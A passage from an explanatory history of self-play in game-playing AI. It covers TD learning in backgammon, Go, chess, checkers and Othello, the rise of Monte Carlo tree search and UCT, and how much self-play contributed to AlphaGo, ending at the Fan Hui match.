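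This openness also works against what Pollack and Blair called "mediocre stable states", in which the two sides of a self-playing program stop exposing each other's weaknesses. A chess program might learn to draw with itself or always play the same style of game. Backgammon has no draws, and the dice keep disrupting any narrow style.

Pollack and Blair believed that their networks had reached about the same level as Tesauro's original raw-board networks, but no one had tested Tesauro's against Pubeval. Tesauro (1998) did so in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, over 10,000 games each. His networks won 50.7 per cent with 10 hidden units, 55.7 per cent with 20 and 60.2 per cent with 40. The fair comparison is with his 20-unit network, because Pollack and Blair's was the same size and won 40 to 45 per cent. Tesauro estimated this gap at 400 to 550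 points on the rating scale for human players, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one. His network had also trained to win gammons, which didn't count in this test, so if anything the comparison understated its advantage.

Tesauro suspected that hill-climbing had learned only a linear function. Pubeval consists of two linear functions, one for races and one for all other positions, and hill-climbing had failed to match it. When he repeated the experiment, his best network won 41 per cent of its games, and its weights were still very small when it stopped improving. The squashing function in each unit is almost a straight line near zero, so a network with tiny weights behaves like a weighted sum of its inputs, however many hidden units it has.

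The reply refuted the claim of equal strength and weakened the conclusion that TD learning was unimportant. Pollack and Blair had already softened that conclusion between the two papers, from "non-essential" to not essential "while providing some advantage". TD learning also needed fewer games. Tesauro's 20-unit network needed about 100,000, while 100,000 rounds of hill-climbing took at least 200,000 because every match lasted at least two games.

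But Pollack and Blair were right that self-play could learn backgammon fairly well with almost no means of assigning credit. Their method started with no knowledge and came to win 40 per cent of its games against a decent program. This fits Tesauro's observation that backgammon has a simple linear strategy that plays fairly well. Self-play in backgammon was enough to find that strategy, and TD learning took the networks beyond it. Experiments in other games were needed to show whether TD learning could do the same in a game less suited to self-play.

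### Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. Most early learning experiments used a 9×9 board, as beginners often do. On the full board, a position has around 200 legal moves on average, which makes deep search impractical. The value of a stone also depends on which other stones it can connect to, sometimes far away.

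Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski, in *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go* (1994), first copied Tesauro's approach, using a plain network with 40 hidden units on a 9×9 board. They replaced the dice by having the program choose moves at random, with better-rated moves more likely. The network needed 659,000 games to learn to narrowly beat Wally, a weak free program.

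They then built what they knew about Go's structure into the network. Swapping the colours of all stones and the player to move gives an equivalent position, so they made the network treat the two colours symmetrically. A pattern of stones usually means the same thing wherever it appears, so they also made the network apply the same weights across the board. Finally, they gave it more information about the result by training it to predict the fate of every point, since a finished Go board shows who owns each one, rather than just the overall score.

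With these changes, a network with fewer than 500 weights could narrowly beat Wally after 3,000 games of self-play. The plain network had needed about 220 times as many. Both had learned by self-play with random moves, so the improvement must have come from the network's structure and the richer training signal.

The same small network learned more by playing against other programs. Training against Wally eventually produced better results than self-play, but after about 2,000 games the network became too specialised in beating Wally and got worse against The Many Faces of Go, a commercial program. After another 1,000 games against Many Faces, the network could reliably beat it at a low setting. Training against a fixed opponent can therefore help early on, but the learner may end up exploiting that opponent's particular weaknesses.

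NeuroGo, a program by Markus Enzenberger, got further using only self-play. As Enzenberger (1996), in *The Integration of A Priori Knowledge into a Go Playing Neural Network*, explained, the program treated each connected string of stones as one unit and linked units according to relations such as being adjacent or belonging to the same group. Its inputs included the number of liberties and whether the opponent could capture a string in a ladder, a long forced chase. A separate algorithm recognised certain strings that were safe from capture. The network could then learn that a string with two secure internal spaces is safe, regardless of its shape or position. NeuroGo chose its training moves with probability

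P(m) = exp(v(m) / 0.35) / Σ exp(v(i) / 0.35)

where v(m) is the value of move m and the sum runs over all legal moves i. A move with a value 0.35 higher than another was therefore about 2.7 times as likely. After about 4,500 games, the largest version was level with Many Faces at setting 8 of 20 on the 9×9 board.

This was progress, but the standard was low. According to Schraudolph and colleagues, conventional Go programs still played barely better than human beginners. Both projects showed that self-play could work in a game without dice if people first described the board in a suitable way, although both programs remained far weaker than strong human players.

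### Chess

Sebastian Thrun's program NeuroChess had even more help. In *Learning To Play the Game of Chess* (1995), Thrun considered the raw board a poor input because small changes to a chess position can greatly change its value. He instead used 175 features provided by Hans Berliner, who wrote the backgammon program BKG. Each training game began with a random number of moves from a grandmaster game, and NeuroChess then finished the game against itself. With self-play alone, it would have spent most of its time on positions that one side was obviously winning.

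Thrun also trained a second network on 120,000 expert games to predict the position two plies later. The program used this network to calculate how strongly each feature of the current position affected the predicted one. It then trained the value function on which features mattered, as well as on the value of each position. This increased its wins against GNU-Chess, a free program, from 239 to 316 out of 2,400 games, or from 10 to 13 per cent.

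In those games, both programs looked two plies ahead. When GNU-Chess looked four plies ahead and NeuroChess still looked two, NeuroChess won only 11 of 2,400 games. The two extra plies of search outweighed nearly everything that NeuroChess's value function could contribute. Computing a large neural network also took about a hundred times longer than computing a linear function like that of GNU-Chess, so with equal thinking time NeuroChess would have searched less deeply.

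Learning from the final result was also harder than in backgammon. A value function that rated every position as zero would be wrong only at the end of a game, and Thrun found that his learning rule could do little better. To prevent this, he made the final correction 20 times larger. Samuel had worried that scores could agree with one another but have nothing to do with winning. Thrun's experience suggests that using the final result solves this problem only if it is given enough weight.

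Training on expert games also taught NeuroChess a bad habit. It tended to move its queen to the centre of the board in the first few moves, which is usually bad. Grandmasters mostly do this when it is safe, so in their games a central queen is correlated with winning. NeuroChess learned the correlation but not that the move had to be safe. More self-play removed the habit but made training much longer.

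Scott (1997), who ran a website on machine learning in games, wrote in a newsgroup discussion that neither self-play with TD learning nor learning from grandmaster games had worked well in chess so far. If so, self-play was probably not the only obstacle.

KnightCap dealt with the search problem by including search in the learning rule. A chess program scores a position by searching ahead and taking the score of the position at the end of the best line it finds. Baxter and colleagues applied TD(λ) to these end positions and called the method TDLeaf(λ). KnightCap's evaluation function was linear, with many hand-crafted features. The weights started at zero, except for the piece values, which started at reasonable levels. KnightCap then learned by playing people and programs on an internet chess server, and its rating rose from 1650 to 2150, about the level of a human master, in 308 games over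 three days. When Baxter and colleagues instead applied TD learning to the positions on the board, the rating rose by only about 200 points over a similar number of games.

Self-play did much worse than online play. KnightCap played 600 games against itself from the same starting weights, then scored only 11 per cent in 100 games against the version that had learned online, which is a gap of about 360 points by the Elo formula. With only 100 games, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 275 to 510 points, so self-play may have gained KnightCap anywhere from almost nothing to about 200 points.

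Baxter and colleagues attributed self-play's poor results in chess to the lack of dice. When KnightCap played itself, the games tended to be similar to one another and unlike those it would face against people. Online opponents showed it positions that it misjudged and that a good player could force. KnightCap also met stronger opponents as it improved, because players on the server preferred to meet others of similar strength. Pollack and Blair had claimed this same advantage for self-play.

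This experiment is weak evidence of what self-play could do under better conditions. It used only six hundred games, while TD-Gammon's networks took several thousand just to learn elementary tactics, and Baxter and colleagues don't mention adding any random moves. They do mention a more successful experiment by Don Beal and Martin Smith, whose program learned the values of the chess pieces from about 2,000 games of self-play with some random moves. Its values were at least as good as the traditional 1, 3, 3, 5 and 9. But the program had only a handful of numbers to learn, and it relied mostly on search to play chess.

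Evolving a population of players was another way to avoid the problems of a single player facing itself. In *A Self Learning Evolutionary Chess Program*, Fogel, Hays and colleagues had players compete with one another and varied the ones that survived. The best player was rated almost 400 points above the programs they had started from, and it beat Pocket Fritz 2.0, a program of master strength, with nine wins, two losses and one draw. Like KnightCap, it had started from a program that could already play chess.

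### Checkers and Othello

The clearest success in a game without dice came in checkers. Chinook, a program from the University of Alberta, had become world champion using weights that its developers had tuned by hand over five years. In *Temporal Difference Learning Applied to a High-Performance Game-Playing Program* (2001), Jonathan Schaeffer, Markian Hlynka and Vili Jussila reported that TD learning, including learning by self-play, could find weights that performed as well. Samuel had hoped to do this four decades earlier. But people had designed Chinook's features, and the program relied on deep search, so learning replaced only the tuning of the weights.

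Jean-François Isabelle trained an Othello network by self-play with TD learning. Tesauro reported that it convincingly beat a conventional program of "intermediate-advanced" strength and that injected noise had been important. The network played well but had not mastered the game, and Baxter and colleagues listed Othello, along with chess and Go, among the games in which researchers had failed to repeat TD-Gammon's success.

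### Which explanations hold up?

Checkers and Othello show that self-play can work without dice. It probably still needs some source of variety, which random moves can provide, as they did in Othello and Go and later in AlphaGo Zero. But variety is not enough, because the plain Go network also had random moves and still learned extremely slowly. The need for games to end doesn't explain the trouble in Go either. Go's rules forbid repeating an earlier position, so a game can't cycle forever, and Schraudolph and colleagues even started their training with a few thousand games of nearly random play.

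The explanations based on smoothness and simple linear concepts do better. They predict that self-play will work when people choose inputs that make the value function simpler, as happened in Go. The best evidence is the two Go networks of 1994, which learned by the same method and reached a similar level, but at very different speeds. Chinook's success also fits, because its experts had already turned checkers into a set of useful features. In these cases, self-play was good at finding weights for concepts that people supplied, but much worse at finding the concepts.

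Search was a further problem in chess. NeuroChess collapsed against a program that looked two plies deeper, which is hard to explain by a lack of variety or poor credit assignment. In backgammon, by contrast, Baxter and colleagues trained an already good network for 50,000 more games with their search-based methods, and it did not improve, even when it looked two plies ahead during play. This suggests that a value function trained with almost no search was already close to the best one for slightly deeper play, which makes backgammon unusually easy in this respect.

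It is harder to judge Pollack and Blair's idea that self-play works in backgammon because the outcome of a game stays open. They measured this only in backgammon, with one network of modest strength. The idea would help explain why Thrun had to steer NeuroChess away from hopeless positions, but none of these studies compared several games to see whether self-play works better in those that stay open.

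There is also a simpler explanation that the experiments can't rule out, which is that most of them were too short.

| Program | Training games | Help from people | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw-board backgammon network | 200,000 | None beyond the rules | Strong intermediate |
| Plain Go network | 659,000 | None beyond the rules | Slightly better than Wally |
| Structured Go network, self-play | 3,000 | Symmetries, ownership of each point | Slightly better than Wally |
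| NeuroGo | about 4,500 | Strings, liberties, ladders, safe groups | Level with Many Faces at setting 8 of 20 |
| NeuroChess | 2,400 | 175 features, grandmaster games | 13% wins against GNU-Chess at equal depth |
| KnightCap, self-play | 600 | Features, piece values | 11% against the version trained online |

Only the plain Go network was trained on as many games as the backgammon networks, and it was small even by the standards of the time. Thrun expected excellent chess to require far more training than he could run, though he used up to 20 workstations for as long as two weeks. The failures of the 1990s therefore show that self-play was inefficient in chess and Go with small networks and little search, but not that it would have failed with much larger networks and many more games.

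Some Go researchers stopped trying to evaluate every position with one fixed function. Silver, Sutton and Muller, in *Temporal Difference Search in Computer Go* (2012), argued that an accurate function for the whole game was too difficult to build. During play, their program, RLGO, repeatedly spent a few seconds playing games against itself from the current position and used TD learning to adapt its value function to the positions that might come next. The function was a weighted sum of about a million small patterns of stones. With a simple search added, RLGO outperformed the traditional programs on a public 9×9 server. By then, however, the strongest Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which also plays out games from the current position but can work without a learned value function.

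## How did Monte Carlo search join self-play?

Analysts used rollouts to judge backgammon moves after a game, but a program can also use them to choose moves while it plays. It rolls out the position after each legal move, with an existing program, called the base player, choosing moves for both sides. It then picks the move with the best average result. Estimating a value by averaging random samples is called a Monte Carlo method, after the casino.

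*Learning and Improving Backgammon Strategy* (Galperin, 1994) proposed this way of playing. Galperin first used a parallel computer to learn a value function from self-play, and found that simple linear functions gave some of the best results. With rollouts, the program beat the same function without rollouts 75 per cent of the time. He also claimed that it played nearly as well as the best humans and programs, but his only figure is the 75 per cent, which doesn't show how strong either player was.

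He warned that the method could fail if the base player had a systematic flaw. For example, a base player that can't use a blockade will waste it in every simulated game, so building one will look pointless however many games the program averages.

### What rollouts added in backgammon

Galperin then worked with Tesauro on a fuller test, which they presented at a conference in 1996. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (Tesauro and Galperin, 1997) explained why the method needed a supercomputer. Good candidate moves often differ by only about 0.01 points. The result of a single game varies by at least a point, so it takes around 10,000 games per move to bring the standard error down to 0.01. With 20 legal moves, one decision takes 200,000 games.

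Tesauro and Galperin reduced the number of simulated games per move to several tens of thousands by dropping candidate moves during the simulation once they were very unlikely to be best, or were practically as good as the leading move. Each simulated game lasted another 25 to 30 moves, so choosing one real move still took about a million decisions by the base player. To keep up with human tournament players, who take about 10 seconds per move, they used 32 processors of an IBM supercomputer and very fast base players.

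Three of the players were linear networks trained on expert moves, without self-play. Lin-1 took only the raw board as input, Lin-2 was Lin-1 with random noise added to weaken it, and Lin-3 had a few extra features about the risk of being hit. The opponent was TD-Gammon 2.1 with 1-ply play. Tesauro and Galperin also measured how many points each player lost per move on about 800 test positions, using TD-Gammon's rollouts of every legal move to score the choices.

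| Base player | Points per game, alone | Points per game, with rollouts | Loss per move, alone | Loss per move, with rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | – | – | 0.330 | 0.131 |
| Lin-1 | −0.52 | −0.01 | 0.040 | 0.012 |
| Lin-2 | −0.65 | −0.02 | 0.067 | 0.018 |
| Lin-3 | −0.32 | +0.04 | 0.029 | 0.007 |

The match results with rollouts have a standard error of about 0.02 points, so Lin-1 and Lin-2 were level with TD-Gammon and Lin-3 was probably a little better. Lin-1 is a weak intermediate player by human standards, but with rollouts it matched a network that had trained on 1.5 million games. It needed no further learning, only five seconds per move on 32 processors. Even rollouts with random moves cut the error by more than half, although the result was still much worse than Lin-1 without rollouts.

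TD-Gammon's network was at least 100 times slower than the linear ones, too slow for full rollouts during a game. Tesauro and Galperin therefore used truncated rollouts, which stop after a few moves and use the network's estimate of the position reached as the result. Each simulation is shorter and less affected by luck, so the program also needs fewer of them. According to the manual of the free program GNU Backgammon, truncation reduces sampling error but adds systematic error, because any bias in the network's estimates carries over into the average.

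A network with 10 hidden units lost 0.0152 points per move without search, 0.0043 with only 9 seconds of search, and 0.0032 with 25 seconds, reductions by factors of 3.5 and 4.8. Search cut the loss of TD-Gammon's 80-unit network by factors of 4.5 and 6.6. Tesauro and Galperin estimated that the best humans would lose 0.005 to 0.006 points per move on this test, which would make both networks superhuman when they used search.

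They were suspicious of the 80-unit result, however, because the same network had produced the test's answers. If it consistently misjudged a kind of position, the test would count its mistakes as correct. The smaller network's results are more reliable, although it had the same input features as the 80-unit network and may have made some of the same mistakes. The human level was an estimate, since no people took the test.

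### A single step of policy iteration

Tesauro and Galperin described their method as a single step of policy iteration. If P is the base player's policy, the improved policy P′ is

P′(x) = the move a with the highest V(x, a)

where V(x, a) is the expected result of making move a in position x and then letting P choose every later move for both sides. Rollouts estimate V. Full policy iteration would then take P′ as the new base player and repeat the process. For problems small enough to store a value for every position, this is guaranteed to reach the best possible policy.

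The theory also guarantees that each exact step improves on the previous policy, but it doesn't predict by how much, and the size of the gains surprised Tesauro and Galperin. In a two-player game, P′ is only certain to do better against an opponent who plays P, because V assumes such an opponent. The matches against TD-Gammon are therefore useful evidence that the improvement carries over to a different opponent.

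Repeating the step directly would have taken too long. One move by P′ takes about a million decisions by P, so rolling out a position with P′ as the base player would take about a trillion. At 100,000 decisions per second, a single move would take nearly four months.

A network that learned from the rollouts could get around this, because it would store some of the improvement in a form that is quick to use. Tesauro and Galperin were investigating two versions of this idea:

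- **Train each candidate position on its own rollout result.** They expected this to lead to the same policy as ordinary TD learning, perhaps more efficiently, because an average over many games is a less noisy target than one game.
- **Train the current position on the best result among the candidates.** TD learning in effect trains it on the move that the base player would choose. The rollouts pick better moves, so the network might learn a policy closer to the best one.

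They gave no results for either version. AlphaGo Zero would later train on the results of its own searches.

### Why Go needed a tree

Go has no dice, so a fixed base player would play the same simulated game every time, and a single game between two weak players gives little information about the position. Go programmers therefore made the simulated players choose their moves partly at random.

*Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go* (Gelly and Silver, 2011) traces this approach back to Gobble, a 1993 program that played at about 25 kyu. Kyu ranks count down from 30 for a beginner to 1. Amateur dan ranks then count up from 1 to 7, and each step is worth about one handicap stone. Professionals have a separate dan scale from 1 to 9. About ten years after Gobble, Bruno Bouzy and Bernard Helmstetter developed the first competitive programs of this kind. In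 their simulations, each player chose uniformly at random among the legal moves, except that it could not fill in its own eyes, the enclosed spaces that keep its stones alive.

*The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012) gave two reasons why random games help even in a game as exact as Go. Randomness keeps a single systematic error from deciding every simulated game, and averaging the results separates positions that are easy to win from those where only a few lines of play win.

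But a flat average also assumes that the opponent replies at random. Suppose that move A allows 50 replies. After 49 of them, the program wins 70 per cent of the simulated games, and after the other one it always loses. The flat average for A is about 69 per cent, so A looks better than a move B that wins 60 per cent of the games after every reply. More simulations would make the average more precise but would not correct this error. A good opponent will find the one reply that defeats A, so the simulated opponent must find it too.

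Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone dealt with this by storing positions from near the start of its simulated games in a tree, along with the games' results. *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006) describes the method. Once a position had enough visits, the program ran more simulations of the moves that had done well for the side to play. In the example, more and more of the simulations after A would include the opponent's refutation, and A's average would fall.

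Coulom also had to decide what value to pass back up the tree from each position. The average over all the position's simulations is too low for the side to move, because it includes games that began with bad moves. The maximum, which is the value of the best-looking move, is too high, because with few simulations that move often looks best only by chance. Coulom compared both with the value from a search twice as long. After 128 simulations, the typical error was 6.4 points of Go score for the average and 41.7 for the maximum. After 262,144 simulations, the maximum was slightly better, with an error of 1.5 points against 1.9 for the average. Crazy Stone used a mixture that shifted from the average to the maximum as the number of simulations grew. Coulom tuned it on 1,500 positions from self-play games so that each estimate would match the one after twice as many simulations, and he noted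 the similarity to temporal-difference learning.

On a 9×9 board, Crazy Stone won 25 per cent of its games against GNU Go with 4 minutes per game, and 36 per cent with 16 minutes. Each figure comes from 100 games and has a standard error of more than 4 percentage points, so the extra time probably helped. By the following year, programs that searched one tree for the whole game were winning tournaments on the full 19×19 board, although Coulom had thought that this approach "does not seem reasonable" for a board that size.

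### The UCT rule

Any such program has to divide its simulations between moves that look good and moves that it has hardly tried. If it always follows the highest average, one unlucky early loss can hide the best move. A gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts has the same problem, which mathematicians call the multi-armed bandit problem. Also in 2006, Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, applied a known bandit rule at every position in the tree. They called the method UCT, for upper confidence bounds applied to trees. In the form that Go programs used, it selects the move a in position s with the highest

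Q(s, a) + c × √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the share of simulations that the side to move won after playing a, N(s) is the number of simulations through the position, and N(s, a) is the number of those that continued with a. The constant c sets the size of the bonus for moves with few simulations. AlphaGo Zero uses a variant of this rule called PUCT.

For example, suppose that a position has had 100 simulations, divided between three moves:

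| Move | Wins / simulations | Win rate | Bonus (c = 1) | Score (c = 1) | Score (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 / 60 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| B | 18 / 30 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| C | 4 / 10 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.08 | 0.74 |

With c = 1, the next simulation goes to C, whose record is the worst but also the least certain. If C loses that game and the next, its score drops to 0.95 and the program switches to B. With c = 0.5, the next simulation goes to A instead of C.

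Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT's chance of choosing a wrong move at the root falls to zero as the number of simulations grows. They tested it on artificial 20-move games with two options at each turn. Flat simulation levelled off at a substantial error rate, while UCT found the correct move after examining about as many positions as alpha-beta search, the standard efficient form of minimax. Kocsis and Szepesvári named backgammon among the games in which Monte Carlo search had already succeeded, citing Tesauro and Galperin's paper.

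Coulom's and Kocsis and Szepesvári's programs are both forms of Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS. Each simulation has four phases:

1. **Descent:** starting from the current position, the program follows the tree, choosing moves for both sides by a rule such as UCT.
2. **Rollout:** when it leaves the tree, it finishes the game with a fast, partly random policy. Go programmers often call this part a playout.
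3. **Update:** it adds the result to the records of all the tree positions that the game passed through.
4. **Growth:** it adds the first position outside the tree as a new one.

### Learned and hand-written knowledge in MoGo

Sylvain Gelly and colleagues brought UCT to Go in the program MoGo. Gelly and Silver (2007), in *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT*, measured the effect of three additions on a 9×9 board, with 3,000 simulations per move:

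| Version | Wins against GNU Go |
|---|---|
| UCT with random playouts | 2% |
| With hand-written playout rules | 24% |
| With rapid action value estimation as well | 60% |
| With a value function learned by self-play as well | 69% |

In playouts, the program followed simple rules: rescue stones that are about to be captured, answer the last move with a common local pattern, capture if possible, and otherwise play at random. Rapid action value estimation, or RAVE, estimates a move's value from every simulation in which the same side played it later, since a good point in Go often stays good for a while. This estimate is biased but quick to obtain, so the program relied on it less as simulations accumulated.

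The value function came from RLGO, the program with a million small patterns. RLGO had learned it before the game through self-play with TD learning, and MoGo used it to set starting values for new positions in the tree. The value function was worth about as much as 50 simulations per position.

The same function worked poorly in playouts. As a player, with little randomness added, it beat the hand-written rules in more than 90 per cent of games. But when Gelly and Silver used it to finish simulated games, MoGo won only 9 per cent against an easier setting of GNU Go, compared with 49 per cent for the hand-written rules and 9 per cent for random moves. All three versions had 5,000 simulations per move, so the function's slower speed can't explain the difference. Gelly and Silver suggested that a policy can play well but still steer games towards unlikely outcomes, which makes their average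 misleading. This is close to the danger Galperin had pointed out. In backgammon, by contrast, stronger base players had generally produced better rollouts.

The version of MoGo released in 2007 left out the self-play patterns and used an improved set of hand-written ones.

### The level reached by about 2012

Before MCTS, the best Go programs ranked at about 5 or 6 kyu on the KGS online server. By the time Gelly and colleagues wrote their 2012 article, the program Zen had reached 4 dan there, which put it in the top 5 per cent of about 30,000 ranked players. On the 9×9 board, Fuego beat Zhou Junxun, a 9-dan professional, in an even game in 2009. On the full board, programs beat professionals only with a large handicap. MoGo needed nine extra stones to beat Kim Myungwan in 2008, and Zen needed six to beat Aoba Kaori in 2010. These wins were single games, so the KGS ranks are better evidence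 of the programs' typical strength.

On a 13×13 board, MoGo gained about 100 Elo points with each doubling of its computing power, enough to win 64 per cent of games against a version with half as much.

The strongest programs also used a lot of human knowledge. Crazy Stone learned about 17,000 patterns from expert games and used them to decide which moves to consider first. MoGo's best later results came from combining a database of expert games with hand-written rules, and Zen added more sophisticated Go knowledge of its own. Erica used a partly different method. It adjusted 2,000 playout settings to bring the average results of its playouts closer to the values found by deep searches, and it reached 3 dan on KGS.

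Huang and Müller, in *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go*, mention that programs still had trouble with several fights at once and with the "two safe groups" problem. To see how such a problem can arise, suppose that a player has two groups of stones that correct play would always save, and wins if both survive. If careless playouts kill each group 20 per cent of the time, independently, both survive in only 64 per cent of simulations, so the program rates a won position as uncertain.

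### Is tree search a form of self-play?

MCTS fits the usual definition of self-play, because the program plays both sides of each simulated game and the result changes how it plays the next one. After a simulation with result z, the value of each move it made inside the tree changes by

Q(new) = Q(old) + (z − Q(old)) / N

where N is the number of simulations that have made this move from this position, including the new one. This is the same kind of correction as TD(λ) with λ = 1. Gelly and Silver accordingly classed UCT as a reinforcement learning algorithm that concentrates on the current position and those that can follow it. Tesauro and Galperin's rollouts meet the definition only in part, because the base player played both sides but never changed.

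TD-Gammon stored what it learned in its weights, which applied to positions it had never seen and carried over to every later game. UCT, a form of MCTS, stores a separate value for each move in each position of its tree, so a result doesn't change its estimates for similar positions elsewhere. Gelly and Silver's version also built a new tree for every move of the real game. It could play thousands of games against itself before making a move, but nothing it learned from them carried over to the next real game.

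## What did self-play contribute to the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol?

AlphaGo combined deep neural networks with a Monte Carlo tree search that used them during the game. Self-play was only part of its training, in which Google told the public the program had discovered new strategies "by playing thousands of games between its neural networks" (quoted in RealKM's article on the AlphaGo paper). *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes the whole training process for AlphaGo Fan and reports tests of the program with parts removed, so it is possible to estimate how much self-play contributed.

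AlphaGo Fan had four learned parts:

| Part | Learned from | Role in a match |
|---|---|---|
| Human-trained policy network | 28.4 million positions from human games | Suggests moves to the search |
| Rollout policy | 8 million positions from human games | Finishes simulated games quickly |
| Self-play policy network | About 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself | None |
| Value network | Over 30 million positions, each from a separate self-play game | Evaluates positions in the search |

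### Copying human moves

The first stage was supervised learning. DeepMind took 160,000 games between strong amateurs, ranked 6 to 9 dan, from the KGS server. These games contained 29.4 million positions. DeepMind kept a million for testing and used the rest to train the policy network to give a higher probability to the move the human had chosen. Training took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs).

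The network had 13 layers and was convolutional, meaning it applied the same small pattern detectors at every point of the board. Each layer combined the patterns from the layer before into larger ones. It had almost 4 million weights, compared with fewer than 500 in the structured Go network of 1994. Most of its inputs came straight from the rules, such as the colour of each stone and its number of liberties. A few came from a small hand-written search that worked out whether a ladder would succeed.

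The most accurate version chose the human's move in 57.0 per cent of the test positions, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best earlier network from another group. It averaged its output over eight rotated and reflected copies of each position, which took 55 milliseconds. The matches used a faster version, which took about 5 milliseconds and predicted 55.4 per cent of moves. Without search, the slower network won 69 per cent of games against the faster one. When both guided a search, the slower network won only 5 per cent, because its search could examine far fewer positions.

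The rollout policy was much faster still. It used a weighted sum of small patterns to choose a move in 2 microseconds, but predicted only 24.2 per cent of human moves.

### Playing earlier versions of itself

In the second stage, DeepMind made a copy of the human-trained network and improved it by reinforcement learning. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, since a network that faces only its latest version can become too specialised in beating it. For each move, the weights changed in proportion to

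z × ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂w

Here p(a | s) is the probability the network gave move a in position s, w is the network's weights, and z is +1 if the side that made the move won the game and −1 if it lost. The derivative gives the direction in which to change the weights to make the move more likely. Every move in a won game therefore becomes more likely, and every move in a lost game less likely. This is a crude way to assign credit, but good moves appear more often in won games, so the errors tend to average out over many games.

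DeepMind repeated the training with z − v(s) in place of z, where v(s) is the value network's prediction on the same scale from −1 to +1. If v(s) is 0.8, a win counts for +0.2 and a loss for −1.8, so the network learns little from winning a position it was expected to win. The change improved performance slightly.

The self-play training took one day. The resulting network won more than 80 per cent of its games against the human-trained network, a gap of at least 240 Elo points. Without any search, it also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, a tree search program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. An earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11 per cent of its games against Pachi.

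Self-play accounts for only part of that increase. In a separate tournament, AlphaGo's network trained on human games, playing without search, won 55 per cent of its games against Pachi, which ran 400,000 simulations per move. Much of the improvement over the earlier network therefore came from imitating people better.

### The value network and its overfitting problem

The third stage trained a value network to predict who would win from a given position. DeepMind first trained it on all the positions in the human games, each labelled with the game's result. The network's mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. It had overfitted, memorising the training examples instead of learning something that applied to other games.

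This happened because a typical game supplied about 180 positions, each differing from the last by one stone and all labeled with the game's result. The network could reduce its error by recognizing which game a position came from and giving that game's result. It had millions of positions but only 160,000 separate results to learn from.

DeepMind fixed this by generating over 30 million new games and keeping one position from each:

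1. The program picked a random number U from 1 to 450, and the human-trained policy played the first U − 1 moves.
2. The program played one legal move completely at random.
3. The self-play policy played both sides until the end of the game.
4. The position just after the random move went into the training set, along with the final result.

The random move added variety, much as dice do in backgammon. The error was now 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, and this small gap shows that little memorisation remained. The fall in test error from 0.37 to 0.234 is not an exact measure of improvement, because the two experiments used different test positions.

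Self-play was useful here because it could supply far more games than the human record. If DeepMind had kept one position from each of its human games, it would have had only 160,000 examples. But self-play was not the only possible way to avoid overfitting. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues later trained a single network on human games to predict both the next move and the winner, giving the winner prediction a low weight in training. Its error in predicting the winner from new KGS positions was 0.185, with no sign of serious overfitting.

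DeepMind also compared AlphaGo's value network with rollouts on positions from human expert games. The network predicted the winner more accurately than the average of 100 fast rollouts at every stage of the game. It was nearly as accurate as rollouts by the self-play policy, while using 15,000 times less computation.

### Why the human-trained policy guided the search

AlphaGo's search was a form of MCTS that used the policy network to decide which moves to examine. At each position in the tree it selected the move with the highest

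Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

P(s, a) is the policy network's probability for the move, Q(s, a) is the average value of the simulations that included it, and N counts simulations, as in UCT. If the policy network gives one move a probability of 0.40 and another 0.01, and the search has tried neither, the first gets a bonus 40 times as large. When a simulation left the tree, AlphaGo evaluated the position by averaging the value network's estimate and the result of one fast rollout.

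AlphaGo played better when P came from the human-trained policy than when it came from the self-play policy, even though the self-play policy was the better player on its own. Silver, Huang and colleagues suggested that this was because people choose a diverse range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. A search can correct a policy's mistake only if it explores the alternatives. If the best move has a probability of 0.20, the search will soon try it, but if self-play has reduced that to 0.001, the search may hardly explore it. This explanation is plausible, but DeepMind did not report a test of it or say how large the difference in strength was. Gelly and Silver had seen something similar in MoGo, where a stronger player produced worse playouts.

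The self-play policy influenced AlphaGo's play in matches only by generating the games used to train the value network. The value network worked better when trained on these games than on games by the human-trained policy.

### What each part was worth

DeepMind ran a tournament between versions of AlphaGo on a single machine, with 5 seconds per move. The versions without the policy network used a simpler pattern-based policy to guide the search.

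| Version | Elo rating | Learned from self-play? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and rollouts | 2890 | Yes |
| Policy network and rollouts | 2416 | No |
| Policy network and value network | 2177 | Yes |
| Value network and rollouts | 2077 | Yes |
| Value network only | 1655 | Yes |
| Policy network without search | 1517 | No |
| Rollouts only | 1457 | No |

For comparison, Crazy Stone, the strongest earlier program in the tests, was rated 1929. The full version of AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs.

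With the policy network in place, the mixture of value network and rollouts won 99 per cent of games against the value network alone and 95 per cent against rollouts alone. The advantage is surprisingly large, since the value network was already more accurate than rollouts on average. Silver, Huang and colleagues thought the two methods had complementary strengths. The value network approximates the result of strong play, while a rollout plays weakly but scores the final position exactly. If their errors differ, averaging the two estimates will cancel some of the error.

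AlphaGo played better with rollouts alone than with the value network alone, winning 61 per cent of games between the two versions. The value network was an important addition to the older rollout method, but it did not yet replace it.

### The matches and AlphaGo Lee

AlphaGo Fan played Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and three-time European champion, in October 2015. It ran on 176 GPUs across many machines, which gave it a rating about 250 points higher than on one machine. It won all five formal games, the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. It also won three of five faster, informal games.

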